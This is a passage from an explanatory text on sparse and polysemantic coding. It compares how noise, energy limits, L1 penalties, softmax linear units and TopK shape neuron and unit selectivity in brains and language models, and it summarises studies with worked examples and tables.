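
### The small amount of noise in a trained network

A trained network in ordinary use has almost no comparable noise. Computers round activations to a limited number of digits. In the common 16-bit formats, the error is at most about 0.05% or 0.4% of the value, depending on the format, compared with 32% variation for the neuron that averages 10 spikes. Repeating a calculation also gives the same rounding error. Language models often pick their next word at random, but only after the network has calculated the probabilities, so the randomness doesn't disturb the units that produced them.

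Training can involve much more noise. Dropout, a standard method for preventing a network from memorising its training data, sets each activation to zero with some fixed probability and scales up the rest to compensate, but only during training. If the probability is one half, a feature that relies on one unit at strength 1 comes through as either 0 or 2, with a variance of 1. If four units each carry a quarter of the feature, the variance falls to 1/4.

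Dropout therefore favours spreading each feature over several units. If a network has few units to spare, units then have to represent more than one feature, so at least this form of noise works against a code with one feature per unit.

### Why overlap leaves less room for noise

The argument for the premise starts with the false signals that overlapping features cause. Suppose a reading is 1 when a feature is present. If the feature has its own unit, the reading is 0 when the feature is absent. If its direction overlaps with another feature's, the reading may be 0.3 when it is absent but the other feature is present. Without noise, a threshold of 0.5 perfectly separates presence from absence in both codes.

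If each reading has added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, separate units give an error 0.6% of the time, because the noise has to move the reading by 0.5 to cause one. With overlap, even the best threshold, 0.65, leaves a margin of only 0.35, and errors happen 4% of the time. Overlap, which did no harm in the noiseless network, therefore makes errors more than six times as common.

This is a reason for a noisy system to use less superposition, if it has enough units to do so. It doesn't apply to polysemantic units that come from rotating the code. Two features at right angles stay at right angles after the rotation, and if every unit has independent noise of the same size, the noise also looks the same. So this kind of noise can't favour a code with one feature per unit over its rotated version.

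### What training with noise does to units

Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues reported in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* (2023) that noise alone, with no penalty on activity, could make units fire sparsely. Bricken's doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), gives the full account. The main network had one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. It received small colour photographs, either as pixels or as lists of 256 numbers from another network, with random noise added, and had to output the clean originals.

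The effect depends on how noise passes through a ReLU. The table shows how far a unit's output moves from its noise-free value when noise with a standard deviation of 1 is added to the unit's weighted sum.

| Weighted sum without noise | Output without noise | Average shift of the output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
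| 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.0004 | 1.00 |

A ReLU unit blocks the noise when its input is well below zero and passes on all of it when its input is well above zero. Near zero, it cuts off the downward fluctuations but not the upward ones, so the noise raises its average output. Training with noise therefore acts as if the loss had three more terms. One favours units that are silent on most inputs, and another favours units that stay away from the threshold, either clearly off or strongly on.

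The last term concerns pairs of units. All units receive the same noisy input, so two active units with similar weights make similar errors, and these errors add up in the reconstruction. The total error is smaller when units respond to different parts of the input and are rarely active together. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal.

As Bricken and his co-authors predicted, networks trained with more noise had fewer units active for each image, though every unit still responded to some images. With enough noise on the pixels, many units came to detect edges, like simple cells in V1, or spots with a contrasting surround, like cells in the retina. Training on the same photographs with an L1 penalty produced edge detectors and textures but no spots. When the researchers gradually removed the noise during training, the networks stayed sparse and reconstructed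 images just as well.

Noise also made small language models sparser. Bricken and his co-authors added noise before the feedforward layers of a three-block model and removed it after 200,000 training steps. At one fairly high noise level, the share of active units fell from 17% to 6% in the first block, from 18% to 2% in the second and from 30% to 13% in the third, with no significant loss of performance.

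Units with sigmoid or tanh functions, which are flat at both ends, did not become sparse. They can block noise by being fully on as well as fully off. In AlexNet, an older image network, noise on the pixels left some units unresponsive to any input, and accuracy on new images fell from 82% to about 62%, even after the researchers removed the noise.

In another experiment, Bricken and his co-authors added noise deeper inside a three-layer network. Training made the weights and biases of the earlier layers very large, so that the activations dwarfed the noise. Because of the scaling symmetry, noise inside the network alone pushes activity up, while an energy penalty alone pushes it down. A brain faces both pressures, so it can't escape either one just by changing the scale of its activity.

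Bricken and colleagues present noise as an explanation for sparse firing that complements the usual one, saving energy. The thesis suggests that handling noise may be the main reason for sparse coding, with energy savings as an added benefit. The experiments show that noise is sufficient to produce sparse firing in these networks, which is a weaker claim. They also add the noise to the input, where it resembles the random arrival of light at the eye more than the variable firing of cortical neurons. Bricken acknowledges that some biological noise depends on neural activity. This dependence could well strengthen the effect, because a silent Poisson neuron adds no noise.

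Bricken suggests that noise might reduce polysemanticity, but he and his co-authors didn't measure how many features each unit represented, so they didn't test the idea. Edge detectors are a good sign, although a unit can fire sparsely and still have several meanings.

### Do monosemantic features cope better with noise?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interpretability*, compared how well more and less monosemantic features tolerated noise. They first trained an image network, without labels, to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. They made its features more monosemantic either by adding a ReLU to the output during this training, so that features could not be negative, or by training a sparse autoencoder afterwards. The autoencoder rebuilt the network's output from a layer that kept only its K largest activations. In each case, they then trained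 a linear classifier on the features to recognise 100 kinds of objects.

| Accuracy on 100 kinds of objects | Standard features | Sparse autoencoder | Nonnegative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean labels and images | 66.8% | 66.1% | 66.8% |
| 90% of training labels wrong | 34.5% | 45.7% | 48.1% |
| Strong random noise on test images | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.3% |

The more monosemantic features did about as well on clean data and much better with wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because well-separated features make it harder for a classifier to fit random label errors. The gains were smaller when the noise was in the images, at 1.8 and 4.4 percentage points.

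The features were not very monosemantic, however. For each unit, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of activating images that came from its most common class. The share was 12.3% for nonnegative training, 7.2% for the autoencoder and 1.0% for the standard features, which is chance level for 100 equally common classes. This measure would miss any unit that stands for one thing many classes share, such as a texture. Sparsity changed along with monosemanticity, so either could be responsible for the gains.

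Wrong labels are also very different from unreliable neurons. They affect what a classifier learns from fixed features, whereas a neuron's variability changes the features themselves. The result with noisy images is more relevant to the premise because the noise passes through the network to the units, but the advantage there was modest.

In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, researchers added increasing amounts of random noise to the input of a recurrent network that modelled prefrontal cortex. The number of units with mixed selectivity, which respond to combinations of task variables, fell faster than the number that responded to a single variable. This seems to support the premise, but the network's performance fell along with its mixed selectivity, so the noise removed responses that the network needed for its task. Some of the loss may also come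 from how the researchers counted units. They used statistical tests, and noise hides a weak response to a combination sooner than a strong response to one variable.

### The same spikes in one neuron or ten

Noise can also be a reason to use several neurons for the same feature, depending on how the noise grows with activity. Suppose a feature causes 100 spikes on average. If one Poisson neuron sends them all, the count has a standard deviation of 10, so the signal-to-noise ratio (the mean divided by the standard deviation) is 10. If ten independent Poisson neurons send an average of 10 spikes each, each count has a variance of 10. The variances add up to 100, so the ratio is still 10. With independent Poisson neurons, an average of n spikes gives a ratio of √n however many neurons send them.

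Other kinds of noise are not neutral. The table compares three, with 100 spikes in every case.

| Noise in each neuron | Signal-to-noise ratio, one neuron | Signal-to-noise ratio, ten neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson (variance equal to the mean) | 10 | 10 |
| Constant (standard deviation of 5 spikes at any rate) | 20 | 6.3 |
| Proportional (standard deviation 20% of the mean) | 5 | 15.8 |

Constant noise favours concentrating a feature in one neuron, since every additional neuron adds its own noise. Noise whose standard deviation is proportional to activity, such as dropout, favours spreading the feature across many neurons. Cortex is close to the neutral case, where noise favours neither, because its Fano factors (the variance of the spike count divided by its mean) are near 1. Limits on firing rate still favour spreading in cortex. To send 100 spikes in a fifth of a second, one neuron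 would need to fire at 500 Hz, far faster than most cortical neurons can manage, while ten neurons would need to fire at only 50 Hz each.

None of this determines how many features each neuron responds to. In the earlier example of 100 neurons, each feature drives either a private pair or a pair whose neurons also respond to other features. Suppose one feature is present, each of its two neurons sends an average of 3 Poisson spikes, and all other neurons are silent. With private pairs, a single spike from either neuron identifies the feature, so the code fails only when both stay silent, which happens 0.25% of the time. With shared pairs, both neurons must send at least one spike, and the code fails 9.7% of the time.

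For the same number of spikes, the shared code makes about 40 times as many errors as the private code. To match the private code's error rate, it needs about 13.4 spikes instead of 6. But the shared code identifies one feature among 4,950, which takes 12.3 bits of information, while the private code identifies one among 50, which takes 5.6 bits. Both codes therefore use about 1.1 spikes per bit, so the extra spikes that sharing needs because of noise are in proportion to the extra information it conveys.

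Bricken notes that some networks become less sparse as noise increases. Associative memories, which retrieve a stored pattern from an imperfect version of it, activate only the closest match when the noise is low. When the noise is high, they average over many stored patterns, which gives a less accurate but roughly correct answer. Attention, the mechanism language models use to look up relevant earlier words, behaves the same way.

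### Combinations are more reliable than single properties

So far each input has had one feature, but real objects have several properties. Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020), in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, asked how noisy neurons with a limited number of spikes should encode these properties. An object in their model has K properties, such as shape and colour, each with n possible values. In a pure code, each neuron responds to one value of one property, such as "red". In a mixed code of order O, each neuron responds only to a particular combination of O values. An order-2 neuron might fire for red squares but not for blue squares or red triangles.

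They measured how far apart the population's responses to the two most similar objects are, because noise is most likely to confuse those two. For a fixed amount of energy, counted as the sum of squared rates, the squared distance works out as

squared distance / energy = 2O / K

so it grows steadily with the order of the code. They then estimated the probability of mistaking one object for another as

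error ≈ N × Q(SNR / √(2K/O))

SNR is the square root of the total energy, divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Q(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by more than x standard deviations, and N is the number of objects at the smallest distance from the correct one. The table shows the results of the formulas for objects with three properties, each with ten possible values, at an SNR of 9.

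| Each neuron responds to | Neurons needed | Neurons active per object | Squared distance per unit of energy | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value | 30 | 3 | 0.67 | 1 in 310 |
| A combination of two values | 300 | 3 | 1.33 | 1 in 360,000 |
| A combination of three values | 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 10 million |

Johnston and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, and similar results with Poisson noise and with the number of spikes as the energy cost. A simple Poisson case shows why. Suppose each object causes 9 spikes on average, and neurons that shouldn't respond are silent. The pure code divides the spikes among three neurons, an average of 3 each. If any of the three stays silent, the object's value for that neuron's property is lost, and this happens 14% of the time. In the order-2 code, any two of the three active neurons identify the whole object, so the code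 fails only 0.7% of the time. The order-3 code puts all the spikes in one neuron and fails 0.01% of the time.

The pure code splits its spikes among three separate messages, while each spike in a mixed code carries information about several properties at once. This is consistent with the Poisson calculation above, because the ten neurons there all carried the same message.

Whether the result counts against the premise depends on what "one meaning" is. Whittington and colleagues would call a neuron for red squares mixed, because its firing depends on two factors. But it responds to one coherent kind of object, so it isn't polysemantic. Johnston and colleagues' neurons require red and square together, which makes them more selective, whereas neurons in superposition respond to one feature or another. The most reliable code in the table, with one neuron for each possible object, is about as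 far from superposition as a code can be.

So in this model, noise works against disentangled neurons without favouring polysemantic ones. This weakens the version of the argument that relies on the theorem about single variables, because the energy limit and the noise then favour different codes. The argument would be stronger if it defined a feature loosely enough to include combinations of variables, though this makes "one meaning per neuron" much easier to satisfy.

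Alignment with individual neurons is also optional here. Johnston and colleagues note that rotating the most mixed code, so that nearly every neuron responds to every object, leaves all the distances between responses unchanged. With independent Gaussian noise and a penalty on squared firing rates, the rotated code is equally reliable and its penalty is no higher. They suspect that it would be harder to build in real circuits, which is an argument about wiring rather than noise.

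However, the number of neurons a mixed code needs grows very quickly with its order, and these neurons use energy even when silent. When Johnston and colleagues included this energy use, pure codes performed better when total energy was low, and mixed codes did better above a threshold that rises with both K and n. They predict that neurons should combine fewer properties in brain areas that distinguish many fine values, such as early visual areas, and more in areas that deal with a few broad categories, such as prefrontal cortex.

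The size of errors can matter more than their number. In the fully mixed code every object is equally far from every other, so a line at 90 degrees is as likely to be mistaken for one at 180 degrees as for one at 100. When energy is scarce, pure and slightly mixed codes give a smaller average squared error. Neurons that respond to a range of neighbouring values reduce this problem, making errors smaller but more frequent. Mixed codes can also do worse when noise in the input can change a value to any other, because the error occurs before the neurons combine the values.

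Johnston and colleagues also analysed recordings from 61 neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys performing a task with two unrelated variables, the category of a moving pattern and the direction of an eye movement. Combining the two didn't help with the task, yet 31 of the neurons responded to specific combinations. They take this as a sign that brains mix variables for reliability, though other explanations are possible, such as random wiring. They also cite work on bats, whose head-direction cells shift towards responding to combinations of horizontal and vertical angle during fast manoeuvres, when there is little time to average out noise, and towards responding to single angles during steady flight.

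### What a cortex short of energy gives up

Energy and precision compete, because averaging away noise takes more spikes or stronger synapses. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022), in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, found that a shortage of food made neurons' responses less selective in mice, which is evidence against the idea that saving energy makes neurons more selective.

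The researchers restricted the food of adult male mice for two to three weeks, until the mice were at 85% of their normal weight, while a control group ate freely. Before each recording, all the mice could eat until they were full, so that the results would reflect the long shortage and not immediate hunger. The researchers then recorded from neurons in the upper layers of visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes.

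The excitatory currents flowing into neurons were 29% smaller in the food-restricted mice, so the neurons needed 29% less ATP to pump the sodium back out. Padamsey and colleagues used a fluorescent sensor to confirm that the neurons used less ATP. But the neurons fired at the same rate as those in the control group. In the revised rodent budget, receptors use half of the signalling energy, so cutting their use by 29% saves about 15% of the total. To save as much by firing less, the neurons would have had to slow from 4 Hz to about 3.3 Hz.

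The neurons kept firing at the same rate because they became easier to excite. Their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold, and their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more. But random fluctuations also set off spikes more easily. When the mice saw moving stripes, their neurons responded to a 32% broader range of orientations than those of the control group. The food-restricted mice were also worse at telling apart similar images. Their levels of leptin, a hormone that fat cells release, had fallen during the restriction, and giving them leptin restored the precision of their vision.

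*Shared input and recurrency in neural networks for metabolically efficient information transmission* relates metabolic cost to noise that neurons share. In its model, inhibitory feedback reduces the shared noise but uses energy, so a cortical area short of energy can weaken its synapses and tolerate more shared noise.

The effect may be largely specific to males. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), in *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, restricted the food of female mice until they had lost the same share of their weight as the earlier males, then compared the two groups. Orientation selectivity, measured by imaging the neurons' activity, fell by 27% in males and 13% in females, and ATP use fell by 24% and 12%. Neither change in females was statistically significant, and their leptin levels fell much less than the males' did. Padamsey and colleagues say they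 can't rule out a smaller effect in females.

In male mice, at least, the cortex saved energy on synapses during an energy shortage, which made its responses noisier and its neurons less selective. This is evidence about how an adult brain adjusts over a few weeks, and a permanent limit on energy may have had different effects over evolution. A neuron with broader orientation tuning also still responds to orientation, so it hasn't become polysemantic. But the result shows that an energy shortage doesn't have to reduce spiking, and that saving energy can reduce selectivity, when the argument predicts that it should increase it.

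## Penalties that make network activations smaller or rarer

If an energy cost makes neurons quiet and specialised, a similar penalty on activations during training should do the same to a network's units. Researchers have tested versions of this idea since 2022. Judging their results requires a baseline, because language models already have fairly sparse activations without a penalty.

### Sparse activity without a penalty

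Li, You and colleagues (2022), in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, counted the nonzero activations in T5-Base, a language model with ReLU units, during training. About half of the activations were nonzero at the start, since random weights make positive and negative sums equally likely. By the end, the average was 2.7%, and layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. Each layer has 3,072 hidden units, so a token activated about 80 of them on average.

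In the first layer, about 93.5% of the units were active on fewer than 10% of tokens, and every unit was active on some. Wider layers had more active units, but these made up a smaller share of the layer.

Li and colleagues trained an image network on entirely random labels and found that fewer than 10% of the units in each layer were active, so sparse activity might not come only from the rarity of features in the world. They suspect that sparsity starts early in training, and they proved that the first training steps push activations down in a simplified network.

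A small example shows why that could happen. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next, and a network's untrained output weights randomly give one a score of +1 and the other −1. The average loss is 1.13. Halving the activations halves the scores and lowers the loss to 0.81, and with no activity the loss is 0.69. Until the output weights have learned something useful, reducing activity is an easy way to reduce the loss.

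So ordinary training can produce the sparse firing that an energy cost is supposed to explain. The 2.7% is even below the 5.5% that Levy and Baxter's equation gave for rodent neurons in 20-millisecond windows, but the comparison is loose because a nonzero activation, unlike a spike, can be tiny.

Most recent language models replace the plain ReLU with hidden units that multiply two numbers. One of these, the gate, passes through a smooth function that almost never outputs exactly zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how many activations such models can do without. For each token, they kept the largest activations, up to a fixed fraction of the sum of absolute activations, and set the rest to zero. They then found the highest share of zeros at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy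 on nine tasks.

| Model | Share of hidden activations set to zero, pretrained | Same share, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B | 50% | 50% |
| Gemma3-4B | 59% | 63% |
| Gemma3-12B | 69% | 79% |
| Gemma3-27B | 74% | 84% |

Larger models generally tolerated more zeros, though the trend was less regular in the Qwen family. These models are much denser than T5-Base by this measure. The pretrained 27B model still needs about 5,600 of its 21,504 hidden units per layer, roughly a quarter. The measure describes how many zeros the models tolerate, and in ordinary use their small activations are not set to zero.

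None of this makes the units easy to interpret. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained small ReLU language models on children's stories and scored 100 random units from each. A larger language model read the passages that activated a unit most, wrote a description, and then used only that description to predict which of 20 other passages activated the unit. The AutoInterp score is the accuracy of these predictions, and guessing gives 0.5. Units in the ordinary networks scored 0.565 with 256 units per layer, 0.605 with 1,024 and 0.667 with 8,192. A low score could also mean that a unit has one meaning that is hard to describe, but polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, have often been found in such models. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a unit that responded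 to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

### What a penalty does, and how a network can escape it

The usual way to charge a network for activity is to add an L1 cost to its loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average absolute activation

Here λ sets how heavily activity counts in the total loss. Training moves each weight in the direction that lowers this total, so the penalty's effect on an activation depends on its slope at that value. The L1 penalty has the same slope for every positive activation, so it pushes a unit at 0.01 down as strongly as a unit at 10. Under an L2 penalty, the push is proportional to the activation, so it fades as the activation approaches zero.

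Suppose a unit's activation a adds ½(a − s)² to the prediction loss, so that the loss is lowest at a = s. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 × a, the best activation is s − 0.1, or zero if s is smaller than 0.1. With an L2 penalty of 0.05 × a², it is s/1.1.

| Most useful activation | Best activation with L1 | Best activation with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.045 |

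An L2 penalty makes activations smaller, while an L1 penalty also makes them rarer because it sets to zero any activation that contributes too little. Nearly everyone who wants sparse activity therefore uses L1. A drawback of L1 is that a ReLU unit that is silent on every input gets no gradient from either the task loss or the penalty, so it may stay silent for the rest of training.

The scaling symmetry also lets a network reduce its L1 penalty without becoming sparser. Halving a ReLU unit's activations and doubling its outgoing weights halves the unit's penalty. Repeating this makes the penalty arbitrarily small, but the unit still responds to the same inputs.

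Weight decay limits how far a network can evade an activation penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging outgoing weights, because it penalizes the larger weights. If the activation penalty constrains a unit's incoming weights more than weight decay does, the lowest total penalty comes from trading off λ times the activation against the squared outgoing weights. Making λ eight times larger then halves the activation and doubles the outgoing weights, so the unit's total penalty rises only fourfold. Rescaling therefore absorbs some of the added pressure, while the rest affects which inputs the unit responds to.

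Fixing the length of the outgoing weights is a cleaner solution. In the sparse autoencoders of *Towards Monosemanticity*, which rebuild a network's activations from a larger set of sparse elements, each element's outgoing direction has length 1. A strong contribution then requires a large activation, so the autoencoder can't lower the penalty by shrinking activations and enlarging the outgoing weights to compensate. Olshausen and Field adjusted the lengths of their patterns for the same reason. A brain would save less energy by making this trade, because stronger synapses let in more sodium and so use more energy.

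### Toy networks with equal loss and different units

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, asked whether a network must give up performance for each of its units to respond to a single feature. Their task had 512 known features. Each appeared with probability 1/64, so an average input contained eight, and those present had random strengths between 0 and 1. A fixed random mixture compressed the features into 64 numbers. The network passed these through a layer of 1,024 ReLU units and had to output the original 512 features. The loss was the squared error.

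They tested each unit with one feature at a time and divided its strongest response by the sum of its responses to all features. A unit that responds to only one feature scores 1, and they counted units scoring above 0.999 as monosemantic.

Networks that differed only in learning rate, the size of the training steps, reached the same loss but had very different units. With small steps, many units each responded to a large share of the features. With the largest steps, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic unit (one that responds to a single feature), and five more had two. Together, the two units let the network distinguish a feature that was probably present from a false signal that resembled it.

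The monosemantic units had negative biases and the polysemantic units had positive ones. A negative bias works as a threshold. When 64 numbers represent 512 features, the other features in an average input produce a false signal with a standard deviation of about 0.2 on a reading that should be zero. A bias of −0.4 removes all but the largest few percent of these false signals. It also removes weak but genuine readings, which is why a second unit can help.

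Jermyn and colleagues used this observation to guide training. They started all biases near −1, which silenced every unit, and applied weight decay only to the biases. The biases drifted towards zero, and units began to fire one after another. Halfway through training, the researchers switched the decay off. The resulting networks were mostly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried, with no loss in performance.

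They compared this with an L1 penalty on activations. The best penalised network was about as monosemantic as the steered one, and its loss was slightly higher. A penalty that was too strong hurt task performance, and one that was too weak left more polysemantic units. In this setting, penalising activity does produce monosemantic units, but so does changing the starting point, which doesn't raise the loss. The penalty changes which of several roughly equally good solutions training finds.

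The steered networks kept a few polysemantic units, slightly more than one per input: 65 with 64 inputs, 33 with 32 and 130 with 128. These units responded to most of the features at once and together computed a simple linear correction to the output. So some polysemantic units may serve a purpose unrelated to storing several features in one place.

Adding units lowered the loss until there were as many units as features. Beyond that point, it mostly increased the number of monosemantic units. Steering made the loss slightly worse in networks with 256 to 512 units and slightly better in wider ones. Jermyn and colleagues suggest, with little confidence, that networks become polysemantic when they have too few units for the task. Monosemantic units became less common once the average input contained more than about 16 features, a quarter of the number of input dimensions, and had almost disappeared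 at 128 features.

The result is clean partly because the experimenters chose the features, every feature was worth recovering, and the main networks had twice as many units as features. Nobody knows whether it holds for a language model. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the computation that wide layers need by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that dense layers were the better use of computation.

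### Softmax linear units

A designer can also put the pressure into the unit itself. Before their work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function of a language model with one that makes units compete. The softmax of a list of numbers raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total, so that the results add up to 1. The new function multiplies each number by its softmax:

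SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

If four units receive inputs of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps an activation of about 3.8. If each unit receives 1, each ends up at 0.25. The total input is 4 in both cases, but the concentrated pattern shrinks only slightly while the even one falls to a quarter of its size, so a feature with its own unit has an advantage.

With this change alone, the models performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a layer normalisation after the units, a step that subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation. Models of up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models within about 5% of their size.

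To test whether the units had become easier to interpret, the researchers randomly drew 60 units from a new model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five model sizes. For each unit, team members looked at about 20 passages that strongly activated it, without knowing which kind of model the unit came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

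| Model size | Ordinary units with a plausible rule | Softmax linear units with a plausible rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gain in the smaller models appeared at every size and is hard to dismiss. In the largest model, the difference was 25 of 60 units against 20 of 60 (42% against 33%), which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest, without being certain, that larger models have more sophisticated units that take longer than two minutes to understand. In a 16-layer model, the normalisation without the new function gave about half of the gain, so competition between units caused only part of it.

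The normalisation also reopens the scaling loophole. It divides by the size of the whole pattern, so a pattern that the softmax has shrunk comes out large again. The softmax's division therefore has no effect on what the next layer receives, and the model is equivalent to one that multiplies each input x by eˣ and then normalises. Small activations can thus carry features spread over many units, and these features are hard to notice in the units before the normalisation.

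Elhage and colleagues found signs of this. One of them sorted about a thousand passages for a unit that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially before parts of the body. After the normalisation, far more of the weak activations came from unrelated text. The check was informal and not blinded. They concluded that the new function probably made some features clearer and hid others. The models lost performance without the normalisation and regained it when it was added, which the researchers considered moderate evidence that networks need superposition.

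They have since lost confidence in the measure. A unit can have one meaning when strongly active and several when weakly active, and a test that uses only the strongest activations can't detect this, particularly when the design favours clean strong activations. Korznikov and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that reduced activations can hide polysemantic units without removing them. The criticism also applies to brain recordings if an experimenter counts only a neuron's strongest responses.

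### Why one active unit can still have several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* came from a team at the AI company Anthropic that included Jermyn, Hume and the same Bricken who worked on the noise experiments. The team had tried to build language models without superposition by making activity sparse during training. In the extreme case, only one unit was active at a time, so features could not be represented by overlapping patterns of units and superposition was impossible. The units were still polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that the approach was "fundamentally non-viable". They describe the experiments only briefly, so this conclusion rests mainly on their argument.

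This example concerns the average of −log p, the usual training loss of language models, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. Suppose exactly one of four features is present at a time, and each feature has its own next word. The network has a single unit that is either on or off.

If the unit fires only for feature A, the network predicts A's word perfectly when A is present. The other three quarters of the time, it has to guess among three words, at a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.10 nats, so the average loss is 0.82 nats. If the unit fires for either A or B, the network always has to guess between two words, so the polysemantic unit has a lower average loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats.

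The gap grows when the alternative to a shared unit is a very uncertain guess. For example, two equally common features might predict different next words in a network that is also silent on many other inputs, so that 1,000 words are equally likely when no unit is active.

- If one unit responds to both features, the network gives each word a probability of 50% and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats on average.
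- If the unit responds to one feature only, that feature has no loss, but the other has a loss of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.91. The average over the two is 3.45 nats.

This happens because the loss is logarithmic. Raising the probability of the right word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 reduces the loss by 6.2 nats, while raising it from 1 in 2 to certainty reduces it by only another 0.69. Rough information about many features therefore reduces the loss more than perfect information about one.

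The same reasoning applies to networks in which exactly one unit fires at a time. With 100 units and 1,000 equally common features, assigning ten features to each unit gives a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Assigning one feature to each of 99 units and the other 901 to the last unit gives 6.13. Sparse activity can't prevent the second arrangement, because both are equally sparse.

With squared error, by contrast, a unit that responds to one feature can do as well as or better than a unit that responds to two. Suppose features A and B are equally common and call for outputs of length 1 at right angles to each other. A unit that responds only to A has an error of 0 on A and 1 on B. A unit that responds to both produces the average of the two outputs, with an error of ½ on each, so the totals are the same. If A is three times as common as B, responding only to A gives two thirds of the error of responding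 to both. Jermyn and colleagues trained their toy networks on squared error, so their finding that units can respond to a single feature without increasing the loss may not carry over to language models, which are trained on a different loss.

The four-feature example has no penalty for activity. Now suppose there are 1,000 equally common features, one present at a time, and a single on-off unit. Each time the unit fires, it adds a fixed penalty of c nats to the loss. If the unit responds to m features, the best m satisfies ln((1,000 − m)/m) = c.

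| Charge each time the unit fires (nats) | Features the best unit responds to | Share of inputs on which it fires |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 50% |
| 1 | 269 | 27% |
| 3 | 47 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 7 | 0.7% |
| 6.9 | 1 | 0.1% |

This is Levy and Baxter's calculation in another form. The penalty reduces the number of features a unit responds to only by making the unit fire less often. The best unit would respond to a single feature only if the penalty were large enough to cancel almost everything the unit contributes. If features occurred once in a million inputs, the same unit with a penalty of 6.9 nats would respond to about 1,000 of them.

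The example overstates the case for polysemantic units in one respect, because it has no other units to resolve the ambiguity. In a real network several units are active together, and their combination may identify a feature that no single unit does, though each unit is still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues' wider conclusion, that no design can make language models fully monosemantic, is harder to assess. It depends on units being scarce compared with features, and Korznikov and colleagues get much clearer units from very wide layers with a fixed number of active units (see the next section).

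### Language models trained with an L1 penalty

In the most thorough recent test of an L1 penalty in language models, *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) tried to make models faster by skipping computation on zero activations. They used a ReLU for the gate and added the absolute hidden activation, averaged over all layers, tokens and units, to the ordinary loss. With a mild penalty, more than 99% of the hidden activations were zero, and they report a negligible effect on performance.

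If that is right, a language model can do without most of its activity with almost no loss in performance, even compared with T5-Base, where only a few percent of activations remain active without a penalty. Smoother activation functions do have a slight but consistent advantage over ReLU. The hardware savings were modest compared with the sparsity. With custom routines written by Cetin and colleagues, models with billions of parameters ran up to 20.5% faster and trained up to 21.9% faster. The network still has to compute every gate to determine which ones are zero.

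Cetin and colleagues' contributions all concern sparsity, speed and memory, which don't settle whether the units also became easier to interpret. The table above suggests some caution about assuming they did, since a unit that fires on 1% of tokens can still respond to many rare features.

Their models also limit activity differently from a brain. The number of active units varied widely from token to token, and the maximum was often orders of magnitude above the average. An L1 penalty allows this because it applies to total activation over many tokens, so low activity on some tokens can offset a burst on another. Cortex stores almost no fuel and can't build up a reserve for a burst in the same way, so a rule that limits the number of active units at every moment imitates cortex more closely in this respect.

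## Networks that allow only a few active units

The simplest rule of this kind is TopK. After calculating a layer's activations for a token, the network keeps the K largest and sets the rest to zero. It does this for every token, in training and in use. Suppose K is 2 and four ReLU units produce 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2. The layer passes on 5, 3, 0 and 0. If the next token produces 5, 4, 3 and 2, the layer passes on 5, 4, 0 and 0, although the last two activations were also strong.

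An L1 penalty would allow all four units to be active on the second token if activations were smaller elsewhere in the network. TopK also leaves the surviving activations at full size, and rescaling a layer's activations doesn't get around the limit, because the same units are still the largest. TopK removes small activations completely, which softmax linear units do not.

Like the L1 penalty, TopK can produce dead units. A unit that is never among the top K gets no correction from training, so it never changes. Researchers usually give dead units new random weights from time to time.

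### Eight active units out of 8,192

Korznikov and colleagues used the dense networks from the previous section as controls for a TopK model, which they call the Sparse Transformer. They trained five-layer language models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each layer takes in and puts out 256 numbers and has between 256 and 16,384 hidden units. They trained 35 networks, one for each combination of seven hidden-layer widths and five settings of K (8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit), on about 4.9 billion tokens each.

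Their main model has 8,192 hidden units per layer and a K of 8, so at most 0.1% of a layer's units are active on any token. This is roughly a third of the share of neurons that Lennie thought human cortex could keep strongly active. An average unit fires about once in 1,000 tokens.

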